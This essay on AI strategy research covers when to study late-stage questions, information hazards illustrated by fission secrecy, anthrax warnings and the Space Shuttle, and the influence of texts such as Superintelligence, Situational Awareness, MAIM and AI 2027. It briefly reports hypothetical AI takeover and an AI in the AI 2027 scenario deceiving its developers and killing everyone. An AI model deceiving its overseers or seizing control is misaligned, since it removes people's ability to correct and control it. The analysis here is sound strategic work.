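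| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would lead a misaligned AI to prefer a deal to sabotage | Whether AI capable of making deals will appear early |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to each kind of self-report by an AI | Which systems might deserve moral concern, and when; choices that are hard to undo |
| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect one another) | Most detailed arguments | Conceptual foundations; cases that might matter early |

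The essay divides each area into questions that matter early and questions that can wait, so the importance of an area doesn't determine when a particular question in it should be studied. The division also depends on opinions the essay doesn't defend, such as the view that safety-relevant deals with AI systems won't matter in the early period. Someone who disagrees could accept the method and still classify such deals differently.

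Commenters gave other reasons to do some late-stage work now. One argued that researchers who have tried a question may find it easier to hand over to AI, just as an employer who has done a job finds it easier to judge who does it well. The same commenter thought that work on AI welfare could prevent bad norms from taking hold early. Such reasons can fit the framework, which makes exceptions for choices that are hard to reverse and for research that improves later AI help. But if researchers can give these reasons for almost any topic, the burden of proof will rule out little work.

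### How much should the prospect of later work count?

Ord replied in the comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He accepted the argument for any topic that is certain to receive more than 100 times as much work before anybody needs the answer. But he doubted the certainty, and he used a simple calculation to show how much the argument depends on it.

Let V be the value of doing a piece of late-stage work now if no great amount of further work will follow. Let p be the probability that so much work does follow, in time, that the present contribution keeps only 1% of that value. The expected value of working now is then

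(1 − p)V + 0.01pV.

The 1% figure comes from assuming logarithmic returns, under which the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total amount. If the total becomes 100 times larger, an extra unit is worth 1% as much.

With p at 0.5, the formula gives 0.505V, so an even chance of abundant AI help only halves the value of working now. With p at 0.9, it gives 0.109V, a cut of about nine-tenths. A late-stage topic would have to be about 2 times as good as an early-stage topic before the discount to be worth choosing at p = 0.5, about 9 times as good at p = 0.9, and about 50 times as good at p = 0.99.

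Ord argued that a factor of two is often too small to change what someone should work on. People differ greatly in how much they can contribute to different subjects, and a person's best option in one category may easily be more than twice as good as their best in another. A brilliant space lawyer who is a mediocre analyst of the AI industry should probably stay in space law if p is only 0.5. The timing of a question would then be an important factor in choosing what to work on, but Ord denied that it should be used as a filter.

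The same assumptions imply how a whole field should divide its effort. Suppose an early topic and a late one are equally important, and that work on either brings logarithmic returns. The field does best when the last hour spent on each is worth the same. An hour on the early topic is worth 1 divided by the effort already spent on it, and an hour on the late topic is worth roughly (1 − p) divided by the effort already spent on it. These are equal when the late topic gets roughly (1 − p) times as much effort as the early one, which is half as much at p = 0.5 and a tenth as much at p = 0.9. If the late topic is twice as important, the two should get equal effort at p = 0.5. Ord noted that this is more than the minimal investment that Vaintrob and colleagues recommend.

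He was not sure how to relax the assumption that AI provides either overwhelming help or none. One way is to add a middle case. If the total amount of later work is equally likely to stay as it is, grow tenfold or grow a hundredfold, then under logarithmic returns working now is worth the average of V, 0.1V and 0.01V, which is 0.37V. Changing the middle case to hundredfold growth only lowers this to 0.34V. Most of the value comes from the possibility that no extra help arrives, so that is the probability a strategist most needs to estimate.

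### Worlds in which the help does not come

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but objected to Ord's framing. He argued that if late-stage work matters mainly in worlds without timely AI help, researchers should directly estimate how much good they can do in those worlds instead of discounting a general estimate. Such worlds seemed worse to him than worlds with help, but he did not know whether that meant each piece of human work would count for more there or that less could be achieved.

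The distinction can change the answer. If work done now would be worth 2V in a world without help, and there is an even chance of such a world, its expected value is about V and the discount disappears. If the work would be worth only half of V there, its expected value is about a quarter of V. Cotton-Barratt also noted that the simple formula leaves out work that changes p itself. A project that makes timely AI help more likely could benefit many late-stage questions at once.

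Ord agreed that conditioning on these worlds is technically correct. A researcher who has already chosen a late-stage topic can do this quite easily, by writing as if no advanced AI will be available to advise in time. Ord found it harder when comparing topics.

They disagreed more about how high p can go. Ord thought it hard to reach 90% for most issues, but Cotton-Barratt doubted this. He argued that if there is anything like a technological singularity, there will be enormous progress in very many directions, and some of the things people eventually want to do will be much harder than others. For a sufficiently distant problem, he thought the chance that people will have done the analysis by the time it arises could be more than 90%. He compared this to people before the industrial revolution predicting that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone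 went to the moon.

The comparison supports a high p for some questions, such as how to divide up galaxies, which, like going to the moon, lie well beyond the developments that would bring the extra capacity. But the industrial revolution came long before the moon landing, whereas AI might produce the capacity for strategy and the problems that need it within a few months of each other. The question of how to govern the first laboratory that automates its own research has no such interval. Ord and Cotton-Barratt could both be right about different questions, and using a single p for all late-stage work would hide that difference.

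Ord gave three reasons for doubting that AI help will come in time. People outside the leading companies may not have access to the tools. The analysis may be needed earlier than expected, for example because ideas take time to spread before anyone can act on them. And AI abilities are uneven, so they may improve faster in engineering than in conceptual and philosophical work.

The companies' reliance on unreleased models is some evidence for the first of these, and the models' poor results on METR's two judgment tasks are some evidence for the third. Both observations are about current AI, whereas p depends on what AI will be able to do when a question becomes urgent. Still, they are a reason not to assume that AI's help with strategy will improve as fast as its help with software.

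Cotton-Barratt thought that much of the disagreement came from different starting points. He treated timely improvements in strategic capacity as the default and considered departures from it, while Ord gave that future no special status. Cotton-Barratt defended his default by arguing that present or near-term AI could already power useful tools for strategy, and that enough people would want them. He wanted to commit only part of the field's effort to it.

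### Work that needs years to pay off

Work on early-stage questions may finish too late to be useful. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so even if the book were worthless in that case, it would keep 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

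Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* reaches a compatible conclusion. Work that prepares for transformative AI arriving early builds a research community that can turn to other problems if it arrives later. But some work that would be useful only if it arrives late also needs an early start, so not all of that work can wait.

Ord adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable. The case for just-in-time strategy rests on the same forecast of more work later but leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. In the comments on Ord's 2014 paper, one reader argued that working sooner means doing a larger share of the total. Another replied that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only harder ones for the rest, which cancels out the gain. The reply is sound if everyone's work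 will be finished before it is needed. But if a decision has to be made before then, later work can't replace early work, and neglect today is a good reason to begin.

A strategist choosing a topic therefore needs to estimate when the decision will be made and whether capable help will arrive before then. Analyzing inspection rules for a treaty that will be under negotiation next year is clearly worth doing now. Writing a constitution for a society of superintelligent agents probably isn't, though on Ord's figures a few people with a particular talent for the subject might still be right to work on it.

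### From research to publication

These arguments bear more on when to do the work than on when to release it. If someone works on an early-period question because a decision is near, the result has to reach the people deciding, but a private briefing may be enough. Growth depends much more on publicity, because work can only recruit people who see it. Course setting falls in between, because a few well-placed readers can redirect an organisation, but redirecting a scattered field takes something everyone can read. A first attempt at a late-stage question could go unpublished for some years and still serve as a hedge, provided that someone can find it when it is needed.

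Ord's formula also counts only benefits. Suppose publishing a paper soon does harm worth 0.2V that later research cannot undo. If no further work is coming, publication still yields a net gain of 0.8V. At p = 0.9, the expected benefit falls to 0.109V but the harm is still 0.2V, so the paper does more harm than good. The prospect of abundant AI research would then be a stronger reason against publishing a hazardous late-stage analysis than against writing it. But if later researchers would release the same idea anyway, publishing now only brings the harm forward, so the harm to subtract from the benefit is also smaller.

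## In what ways can true strategic writing do harm?

A true strategy paper can do harm only through what its readers do with it. Bostrom sorts information hazards by what passes to the reader, such as specific data, a general idea or a pattern to copy, and by their effect, such as a stronger enemy. A memo on the size of a decisive lead in AI could be both an idea hazard and an enemy hazard. Much of his list, which includes film spoilers and computer viruses, has little to do with strategy papers.

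### Ideas

An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm because a well-prepared reader can work out the details and use the result. Sometimes the reader only needs to learn that something is possible, because then they know that the effort need not be wasted. Suppose a government treats AI as an ordinary industry until it reads that a nine-month lead would be decisive. It now knows that one country might win outright. If the paper had omitted the number, the government could still have hired analysts to estimate it.

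The physicist Leo Szilard tried to contain a hazard of this kind in 1939. Researchers had just discovered that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Szilard saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the result could be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled urging physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and to publish nothing if the neutrons were found. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes a more tentative letter that raised the possibility of secrecy and promised a cable if anyone agreed on steps. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

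Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University had found the same thing independently. They held back their papers, and according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot refused. His group assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, and a mistaken American news release made them think someone had beaten them to the result. Weart found that only the Columbia group was in fact doing a similar experiment.

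In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. An American news service had already written about an explosive chain reaction in February, so the general idea was public. The French added evidence that it might work. Obtaining that evidence took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source, and few strategy papers contain anything so hard to reproduce.

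Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and reluctantly kept their measurement to themselves. The low figure meant that carbon could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Bostrom would call a figure like this a data hazard. The memo's nine months is also a figure, but it is an estimate that other analysts might dispute, so it is much less useful to a rival than a sound measurement.

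### Attention

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea that is already known. An enemy has to find the promising options among countless ways to do harm, and a public warning narrows the search. Bostrom adds that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an attacker. Officials in a rival government may already know that a lead in AI could matter, along with hundreds of other things that could matter. A widely discussed memo from a respected institute could bring this one to a minister's attention.

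The best-known example is a message about biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote on 15 April 1999. It was on a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan. Al-Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". What had caught his notice, he explained, was the enemy's constant worry that almost anyone could make such weapons from ordinary supplies. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

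In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, Leitenberg (2005) concluded that exaggerated warnings were almost certainly the greatest single factor in provoking terrorist interest in biological weapons. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead dated al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to a longstanding ambition, which its leaders regarded as a religious duty. These accounts are partly compatible, because al-Zawahiri's message is good evidence that warnings steered the group towards biological weapons but weaker evidence that they created its wish for weapons of mass destruction.

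The case also fits Bostrom's definition imperfectly, because the warnings were not strictly true. Anthrax is dangerous, but making a weapon from it turned out to be difficult. Al-Qaeda's chemical and biological programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first microbiologist could not obtain a strain that causes disease. An American presidential commission later gave a more alarming account based on classified reports, but it left open how reliable those reports were. Leitenberg judged from the public evidence that the group never worked with dangerous germs. A more accurate warning that stressed the difficulty might have interested al-Zawahiri less.

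### Templates and signals

Bostrom defines a template hazard loosely, as a risk that comes from presenting a template. His examples are a firm that copies a competitor's processes or organisation and a person who copies a bad role model. The reader can use the pattern without understanding everything that makes it work. In the memo on the decisive lead, the template is the method of estimation. The memo may use rough public figures for computing power and staff, but a government could put its own secret figures into the same method and get a better answer. Anthropic seems to have had a similar worry when it cut details from METR's assessment.

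A signalling hazard arises when people's words or actions indirectly reveal something about them. Bostrom's main example is from academia, where important work goes undone because some subjects attract cranks. Capable researchers avoid these subjects to protect their reputations, or add needless mathematics that cranks can't imitate.

Strategy papers also reveal what their authors believe, because a reader can infer from an expensive precaution how serious they think the danger is. If the institute that published a paper advises a defence ministry, a rival may conclude that the ministry thinks a decisive lead is achievable. The rival may then respond to that belief even if it thinks the ministry is wrong.

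Soviet analysts reasoned in this way about the American Space Shuttle. NASA justified the Shuttle partly by promising cheaper launches. Yuri Mozzhorin, who directed a leading Soviet space institute, recalled in 1995 that his staff had checked this claim and found no savings. The Americans had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit and now planned for 1,770. They also planned to bring back 820 tons a year, up from none. His institute concluded that the Shuttle had a military purpose, probably to test laser and particle-beam weapons in space.

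Two mathematicians at another institute, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, made a different guess. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow* (2020), they argued that the Shuttle could dive into the atmosphere, drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow and fly home, with its civilian missions as "good cover". A third suspicion, which a Smithsonian curator described to National Geographic, was that the Shuttle would capture or destroy satellites. "The Americans were lying to themselves" about the cost, as *Target Moscow (part 2)* puts it, but all these analysts assumed that the Americans knew what they were doing.

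Soviet leaders approved their own shuttle, Buran, on 17 February 1976, five weeks before the institute's director signed the bombing study on 24 March, so the study could not have persuaded them to build it, as a popular version of the story claims. *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* (Day, 2019) credits the historian Bart Hendrickx with pointing this out. The decree approving Buran listed countering the military use of space by "the likely adversary" among its aims, so suspicion of the American Shuttle probably did contribute. But nobody has established when Mozzhorin's institute did its calculations, or how much they mattered compared with the wish to keep up with the United States. In Smithsonian Magazine's *White Elephant*, an engineer who worked on Buran recalls that each side saw a military meaning in every step the other took in space.

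The official case for the Shuttle was mistaken, so this too falls outside the strict definition of an information hazard. But a true strategy paper can invite the same inference if its conclusions go further than its published reasons support. If the memo leaves out its most sensitive pages but still calls for emergency measures, readers will wonder what was on those pages. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide a secret may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

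Publishing more does not always solve the problem. Any Soviet diplomat could have read about NASA's civilian plans in the trade press. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze had read some American documents and took them as further evidence of deception.

### Enemies, competitors and commitments

An enemy hazard arises when an actual or potential enemy gains information that makes it stronger and so a greater threat. The information can harm one side more than the other. Bostrom suggests that the United States might avoid developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do and would suffer most once they had copied the design. The memo could also help one side more than the other. The government that is behind might decide to sabotage the leader's data centres before the lead reached nine months, while the leader would gain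 much less from the memo if it already intended to go as fast as it could.

A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor learns something and does better as a result, even without hostile intent, as when a rival job applicant knows more and gets the job. A company that read the memo might use it to raise money and hire a competitor's best engineers, which would harm the competitor but not necessarily anyone else. The public is also at risk if companies respond by cutting safety work. Researchers have used formal models of technology races to study when companies would do this.

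A commitment hazard arises when information makes it harder for someone to commit credibly to a course of action. Bostrom illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't tell when to swerve, so the other driver has good reason to give way. The blindfolded driver loses this advantage if the blindfold slips. Governments have exploited uncertainty in a similar way. Few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but a threat to start a crisis that could get out of hand might be credible, as long as nobody knows how the crisis would end.

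The memo could weaken a promise of restraint. Suppose a government eight months ahead offers to halt its most advanced training for as long as its rivals do the same. While nobody knows whether any lead is decisive, the rivals may trust the offer, because the leader has no clear reason to cheat. Once both sides accept that a nine-month lead is decisive, the rivals know that the leader could secure one with a month of secret work. An estimate of five years would have the opposite effect, since a month of cheating would gain the leader very little.

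### Three conditions for harm

A claim that a strategy paper is hazardous needs more than a plausible type of hazard. Someone who makes it should be able to argue that

- the reader would not soon have had the idea, or seen its importance, without the paper;
- the reader acts on it; and
- the action makes matters worse.

The historical cases meet these conditions unevenly.

| Case | Would the reader soon have had the idea anyway? | Did the reader act? | Did this make matters worse? |
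|---|---|---|---|
| French results on fission, 1939 | Probably not for some months | Yes, in Britain and Germany | It raised the risk of a German bomb, but Germany never built one |
| American warnings about germ weapons | Disputed | Yes, on a tiny budget | No known weapon resulted |
| Official case for the Space Shuttle | Soviet analysts drew the inference themselves | Probably, by building Buran | It cost the Soviet Union a great deal; the effect on the risk of war is unclear |

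The last condition depends on whose interests count. The Soviet Union paid for Buran, which flew once, without a crew, and some Americans may have welcomed that expense. Bostrom similarly notes that the police knowing a criminal's whereabouts is a hazard to the criminal. For a strategy paper on transformative AI, the action counts as harmful if it makes a good outcome for humanity less likely. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the effect is good or bad, because a frightened government may negotiate instead of racing.

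For most strategy papers, though, the first condition is the least likely to hold. The French result needed an unusual experiment, whereas a typical strategic argument combines public facts with reasoning that a competent ministry can do for itself. The Soviet studies of the Shuttle show how much a state's analysts will produce unprompted. Two mathematicians thought of the Shuttle dive-bombing Moscow without needing Washington to publish such a plan, so American silence would not have stopped them.

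Some papers meet the first condition. One sort draws on inside information that a rival can't get, such as the performance of unreleased models. Another makes a connection that experts have overlooked. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner reasoned that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, which would itself undergo fission. Weart calls this a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner hadn't realised that it was one. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission. Small groups with few analysts, such as al-Qaeda in 1999, may also miss ideas that would occur to any large government.

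An author can ask how and when a particular reader would get the idea without the paper. If a rival's planning staff would reach it within weeks anyway, the paper adds little danger, even if its subject is alarming. But it may still add some by drawing attention to the idea.

### How the hazards change as human-level AI approaches

As AI systems approach human-level capability, more readers will already know the main strategic ideas, but those who don't will be able to act on them more quickly. A government that reads a memo about decisive leads ten years before transformative AI can do little immediately except fund research. If it first reads the memo one year before, when it has data centres and strong models, it could cut short its safety tests that week.

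The danger of publishing an idea grows over time if the chance that an uninformed reader would act on it dangerously rises by a larger factor than the number of uninformed readers falls. As an invented example, suppose ten governments might misuse an idea. Early on, eight of them have not thought of it, and each would have a 1% chance of acting on it dangerously after reading a paper that describes it. Publishing the paper at that point would cause 0.08 dangerous actions on average. Later, only two have not thought of it, but each would have a 20% chance of acting, so publishing would cause 0.4 dangerous actions on average.

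Publishing an idea before a rival thinks of it also does more harm when transformative AI is close. If the rival would have had the idea six months later anyway, publication hardly matters with transformative AI ten years away, but if it is one year away, those six months are half the time left.

Idea and attention hazards should shrink for broad claims, such as that leads in AI matter, because ministers will hear these claims from many sources. They will persist for specific claims, such as which step in automating AI research helps the leader most. Template hazards should grow, since more organisations will have the staff and models to copy a method, and AI systems may be able to carry it out. The academic kind of signalling hazard should fade, since few people will think a researcher eccentric for studying human-level AI when company leaders say it has arrived. But readers will search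 more closely for hints about unreleased systems in the writing of anyone with inside access.

Enemy and competitiveness hazards are most serious when competitors are so close that small gains could change their ranking, as the leading American AI companies were in early 2026. Commitment hazards depend more on diplomacy, because a paper can only undermine promises that someone has made. They would be greatest during talks on a slowdown, when negotiators would also have the most use for a good estimate of what a lead is worth.

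## What happened after influential AI strategy texts were published?

Five well-known texts on the strategy of advanced AI have appeared since 2014, and people have credited or blamed each of them for later events, though those events may have had other causes. The best evidence of influence is a reader who names the text and then does something specific that it recommends and that nothing else had already pushed them to do. Few cases come close to meeting this standard.

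### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that AI far beyond human ability could follow soon after human-level AI, would be very hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. He also warned that the first project to build it might gain a lead that nobody could challenge. After reading the book, Elon Musk said publicly in August 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote in his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

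On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The two announced OpenAI that December, with themselves as co-chairs. The book can explain why Altman thought AI dangerous, but his decision to build it also depended on his beliefs that nobody could stop it and that Google should not get there first.

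The founders stress the second belief in their other statements. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist". According to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said that OpenAI exists because of this insult and that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports evidence, submitted before the trial, that Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the companies run by Page and by Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also names the investor Peter Thiel, who talked with Altman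 about the progress of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

Musk's testimony calls for some caution, because he was accusing his co-founders of betraying a charity and had an interest in how OpenAI's origins were described. OpenAI (2025) states in a court filing that its mission since December 2015 has been to ensure that human-level AI benefits everyone. The jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict does not help to choose between the two accounts. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk had supported the for-profit plans and had sued too late.

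The private emails are better evidence, because the senders did not expect a court to release them. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". That fear is close to Bostrom's warning about the first project's lead, but people who had watched Google buy DeepMind in 2014 could have developed the same fear without him.

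Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a shorter text, seems at first to have had a clearer effect. It criticised the plan for OpenAI that Musk and Altman described at its launch, when Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few and Altman wanted AI to be freely available. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk the post. Sutskever summarised its argument to the others: if AI could improve very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous builder with a great deal of hardware. He replied that as OpenAI got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk answered "Yup". By March Brockman was proposing to tell *Wired* magazine that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

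A blog post that seemed to change a laboratory's publication policy in three months more likely led the founders to spell out a view they already held. Altman had written to Musk in November, before the post existed, that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

*Superintelligence* probably shaped how Altman and Musk saw the danger of AI. It is much less certain that OpenAI's existence depended on the book, since their fear of Google might have led them to found it anyway. It is also unclear whether founding OpenAI made a good outcome less likely. OpenAI gave Google a serious competitor and may have helped start the race its founders feared. But if another company would have challenged Google within a few years anyway, it mattered whether that company's founders had thought about the danger.

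### *Situational Awareness* and the race with China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting a Manhattan Project for AI run by the American government rather than a private one like Altman's. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms, and concluded that human-level AI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence could follow soon after, once AI was doing AI research. He argued that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that they were in effect giving them to China, and he expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work, which a close race would not.

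Ivanka Trump, who held no office, recommended *Situational Awareness* on social media in September 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025, the Trump administration titled its AI action plan *Winning the Race*.

American officials already saw AI as a competition with China before Aschenbrenner wrote. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, urged the United States to win that competition, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Trump called it a wake-up call. The essay may have helped to shift the goal from leadership in AI generally, which the 2021 commission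 wanted, to AGI, which the 2024 commission wanted. But AI companies had also been telling Washington about AGI, and Altman had thought of the comparison with the Manhattan Project nine years earlier. The timing and similar wording make some influence plausible, but they fall well short of showing that the policy would have been different without the essay.

Critics fear that such writing brings about the race it describes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was yet racing. Such talk encourages officials to see AI as a contest with one winner, which leaves less room for public consultation and international cooperation. It can also start a real race. If American officials announce a race that China's leaders have not entered, those leaders might conclude that the United States is seeking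 dominance and spend more on AI. American officials could then cite that spending as proof that they were right, and both sides would have more reason to skimp on safety than before the announcement.

To confirm this account for AI, someone would have to show that China was not racing at first, that it later began to, and that American talk of a race was the reason. On the first point, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence did not support the common American claim that China was racing towards AGI or superintelligence, and that Chinese policy put more weight on applying AI across the economy. His evidence is better for the government's stated policy than for private companies or secret programmes. DeepSeek, for example, openly aims at AGI. The third point is harder still to show, because the United States restricted China's supply of chips during the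 same years in which its officials talked of a race, and Chinese leaders had more reason to respond to the restrictions than to the talk.

It takes less evidence to show that a text caused a one-sided race, because the text only has to have influenced its author's own government. The United States built the atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close. American officials who believe China is racing towards AGI could likewise cut safety testing while China continues as before.

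Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view can reply that if China's leaders will race whatever Americans write, silence only slows the United States down. Both sides are guessing what China's leaders would have done otherwise, and neither has good evidence. Talk of a race could also lead leaders who take the prospect seriously to negotiate instead, though so far the American officials who repeat such talk have mostly called for moving faster.

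### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted that the expectation of sabotage would deter states from using superintelligence to seek dominance. Any state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to the rest. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. It recommends steps to keep the arrangement stable, such as telling rivals in advance how a confrontation would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting other states see into them.

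Deterrence works only on people who know about the threat, so keeping *Superintelligence Strategy* secret would have defeated part of its purpose. But publishing it may have suggested sabotage to officials who had not considered it. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers. If so, the paper did not create the threat, but states could still treat its description of what they are bound to do as permission to do it. Foreign readers might also take the paper for official American thinking, because co-author Eric Schmidt had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence until 2021, and co-author Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with American defence contracts.

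Other analysts replied within weeks. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it has to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. A nuclear attack is also unmistakable, whereas a training run that will lead to superintelligence may look like any other. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, accepted more of the framework but argued that it could deter only if states set clearer red lines and set them early enough. Hendrycks later answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

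This exchange is the paper's best-documented effect. Any effect on governments would be hard to see, because a state planning sabotage would hide it. If no state ever attacks a rival's data centres, that could mean that deterrence worked or that no state had intended to attack. An attack would be no easier to interpret, because the three authors and their critics could disagree about whether the paper had predicted it or recommended it.

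### *AI 2027* and Plan A

*AI 2027* also describes a race with China, but as a warning. In its scenario, an American company finds signs that its AI is deceiving it while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending, the Americans keep going and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Three months earlier, he had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. He sounded less sure with Douthat, but the setting may explain the difference, since a friendly question about a catastrophe invites more caution than a speech to foreign governments. Two months after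 the interview, the administration published *Winning the Race*. This order of events does not show that a story about the dangers of racing caused a policy of racing. Timing alone would be equally weak evidence if the policy had matched what the text recommends.

Some critics thought that the scenario could bring about what it warned of. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that it made frightening outcomes more likely by making them look inevitable and giving little prominence to the points at which people could still change course. She worried mainly that readers would become resigned. Officials might also imitate the scenario if they remember the narrow gap with China and forget the ending in which everyone dies.

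AI 2027 stated that it was a prediction and not a recommendation. It invited readers to argue with it and offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and its second ending showed that one decision could change the outcome. This answers the complaint that the scenario made its outcome seem inevitable better than it answers the worry that officials would imitate it, because writers can't choose which part of a story an official will remember. If the scenario had been self-fulfilling, progress should have matched or outpaced its predictions, but by the group's own grading, progress in 2025 was slower than predicted. That is slight evidence against a self-fulfilling effect, although the scenario could have encouraged a race without speeding up its first year.

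In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its AI 2027 scenario with Plan A, which sets out what its members think governments should do. Plan A begins with alarming AI advances that convince the American government that events are getting out of control, and it relies on a deal with China to slow AI down. The group had said in 2025 that policy recommendations would follow, so it did not write the plan only to answer its critics. But the group was now seeking a different kind of influence. "AI2027 was a forecast, this is a wish-list," one reader commented on Astral Codex Ten, and another thought it was fantasy to assume that the American government would make only good decisions.

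Other readers on the same site objected to the power the plan would create. They argued that whoever decided how fast AI could develop might use that authority to reward friends or keep prices high, and that inspectors looking for illegal data centres might raid innocent people. A reader who expects AI to develop like an ordinary technology would see concentrated power as the main danger and expect the plan to make things worse even if governments carried it out perfectly. One commenter thought cooperation with China was impossible and proposed a nuclear first strike instead. An anonymous comment has no influence on policy, but this one shows that readers can draw conclusions very different from the intended ones.

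### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He did not call for a halt but proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities grow. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

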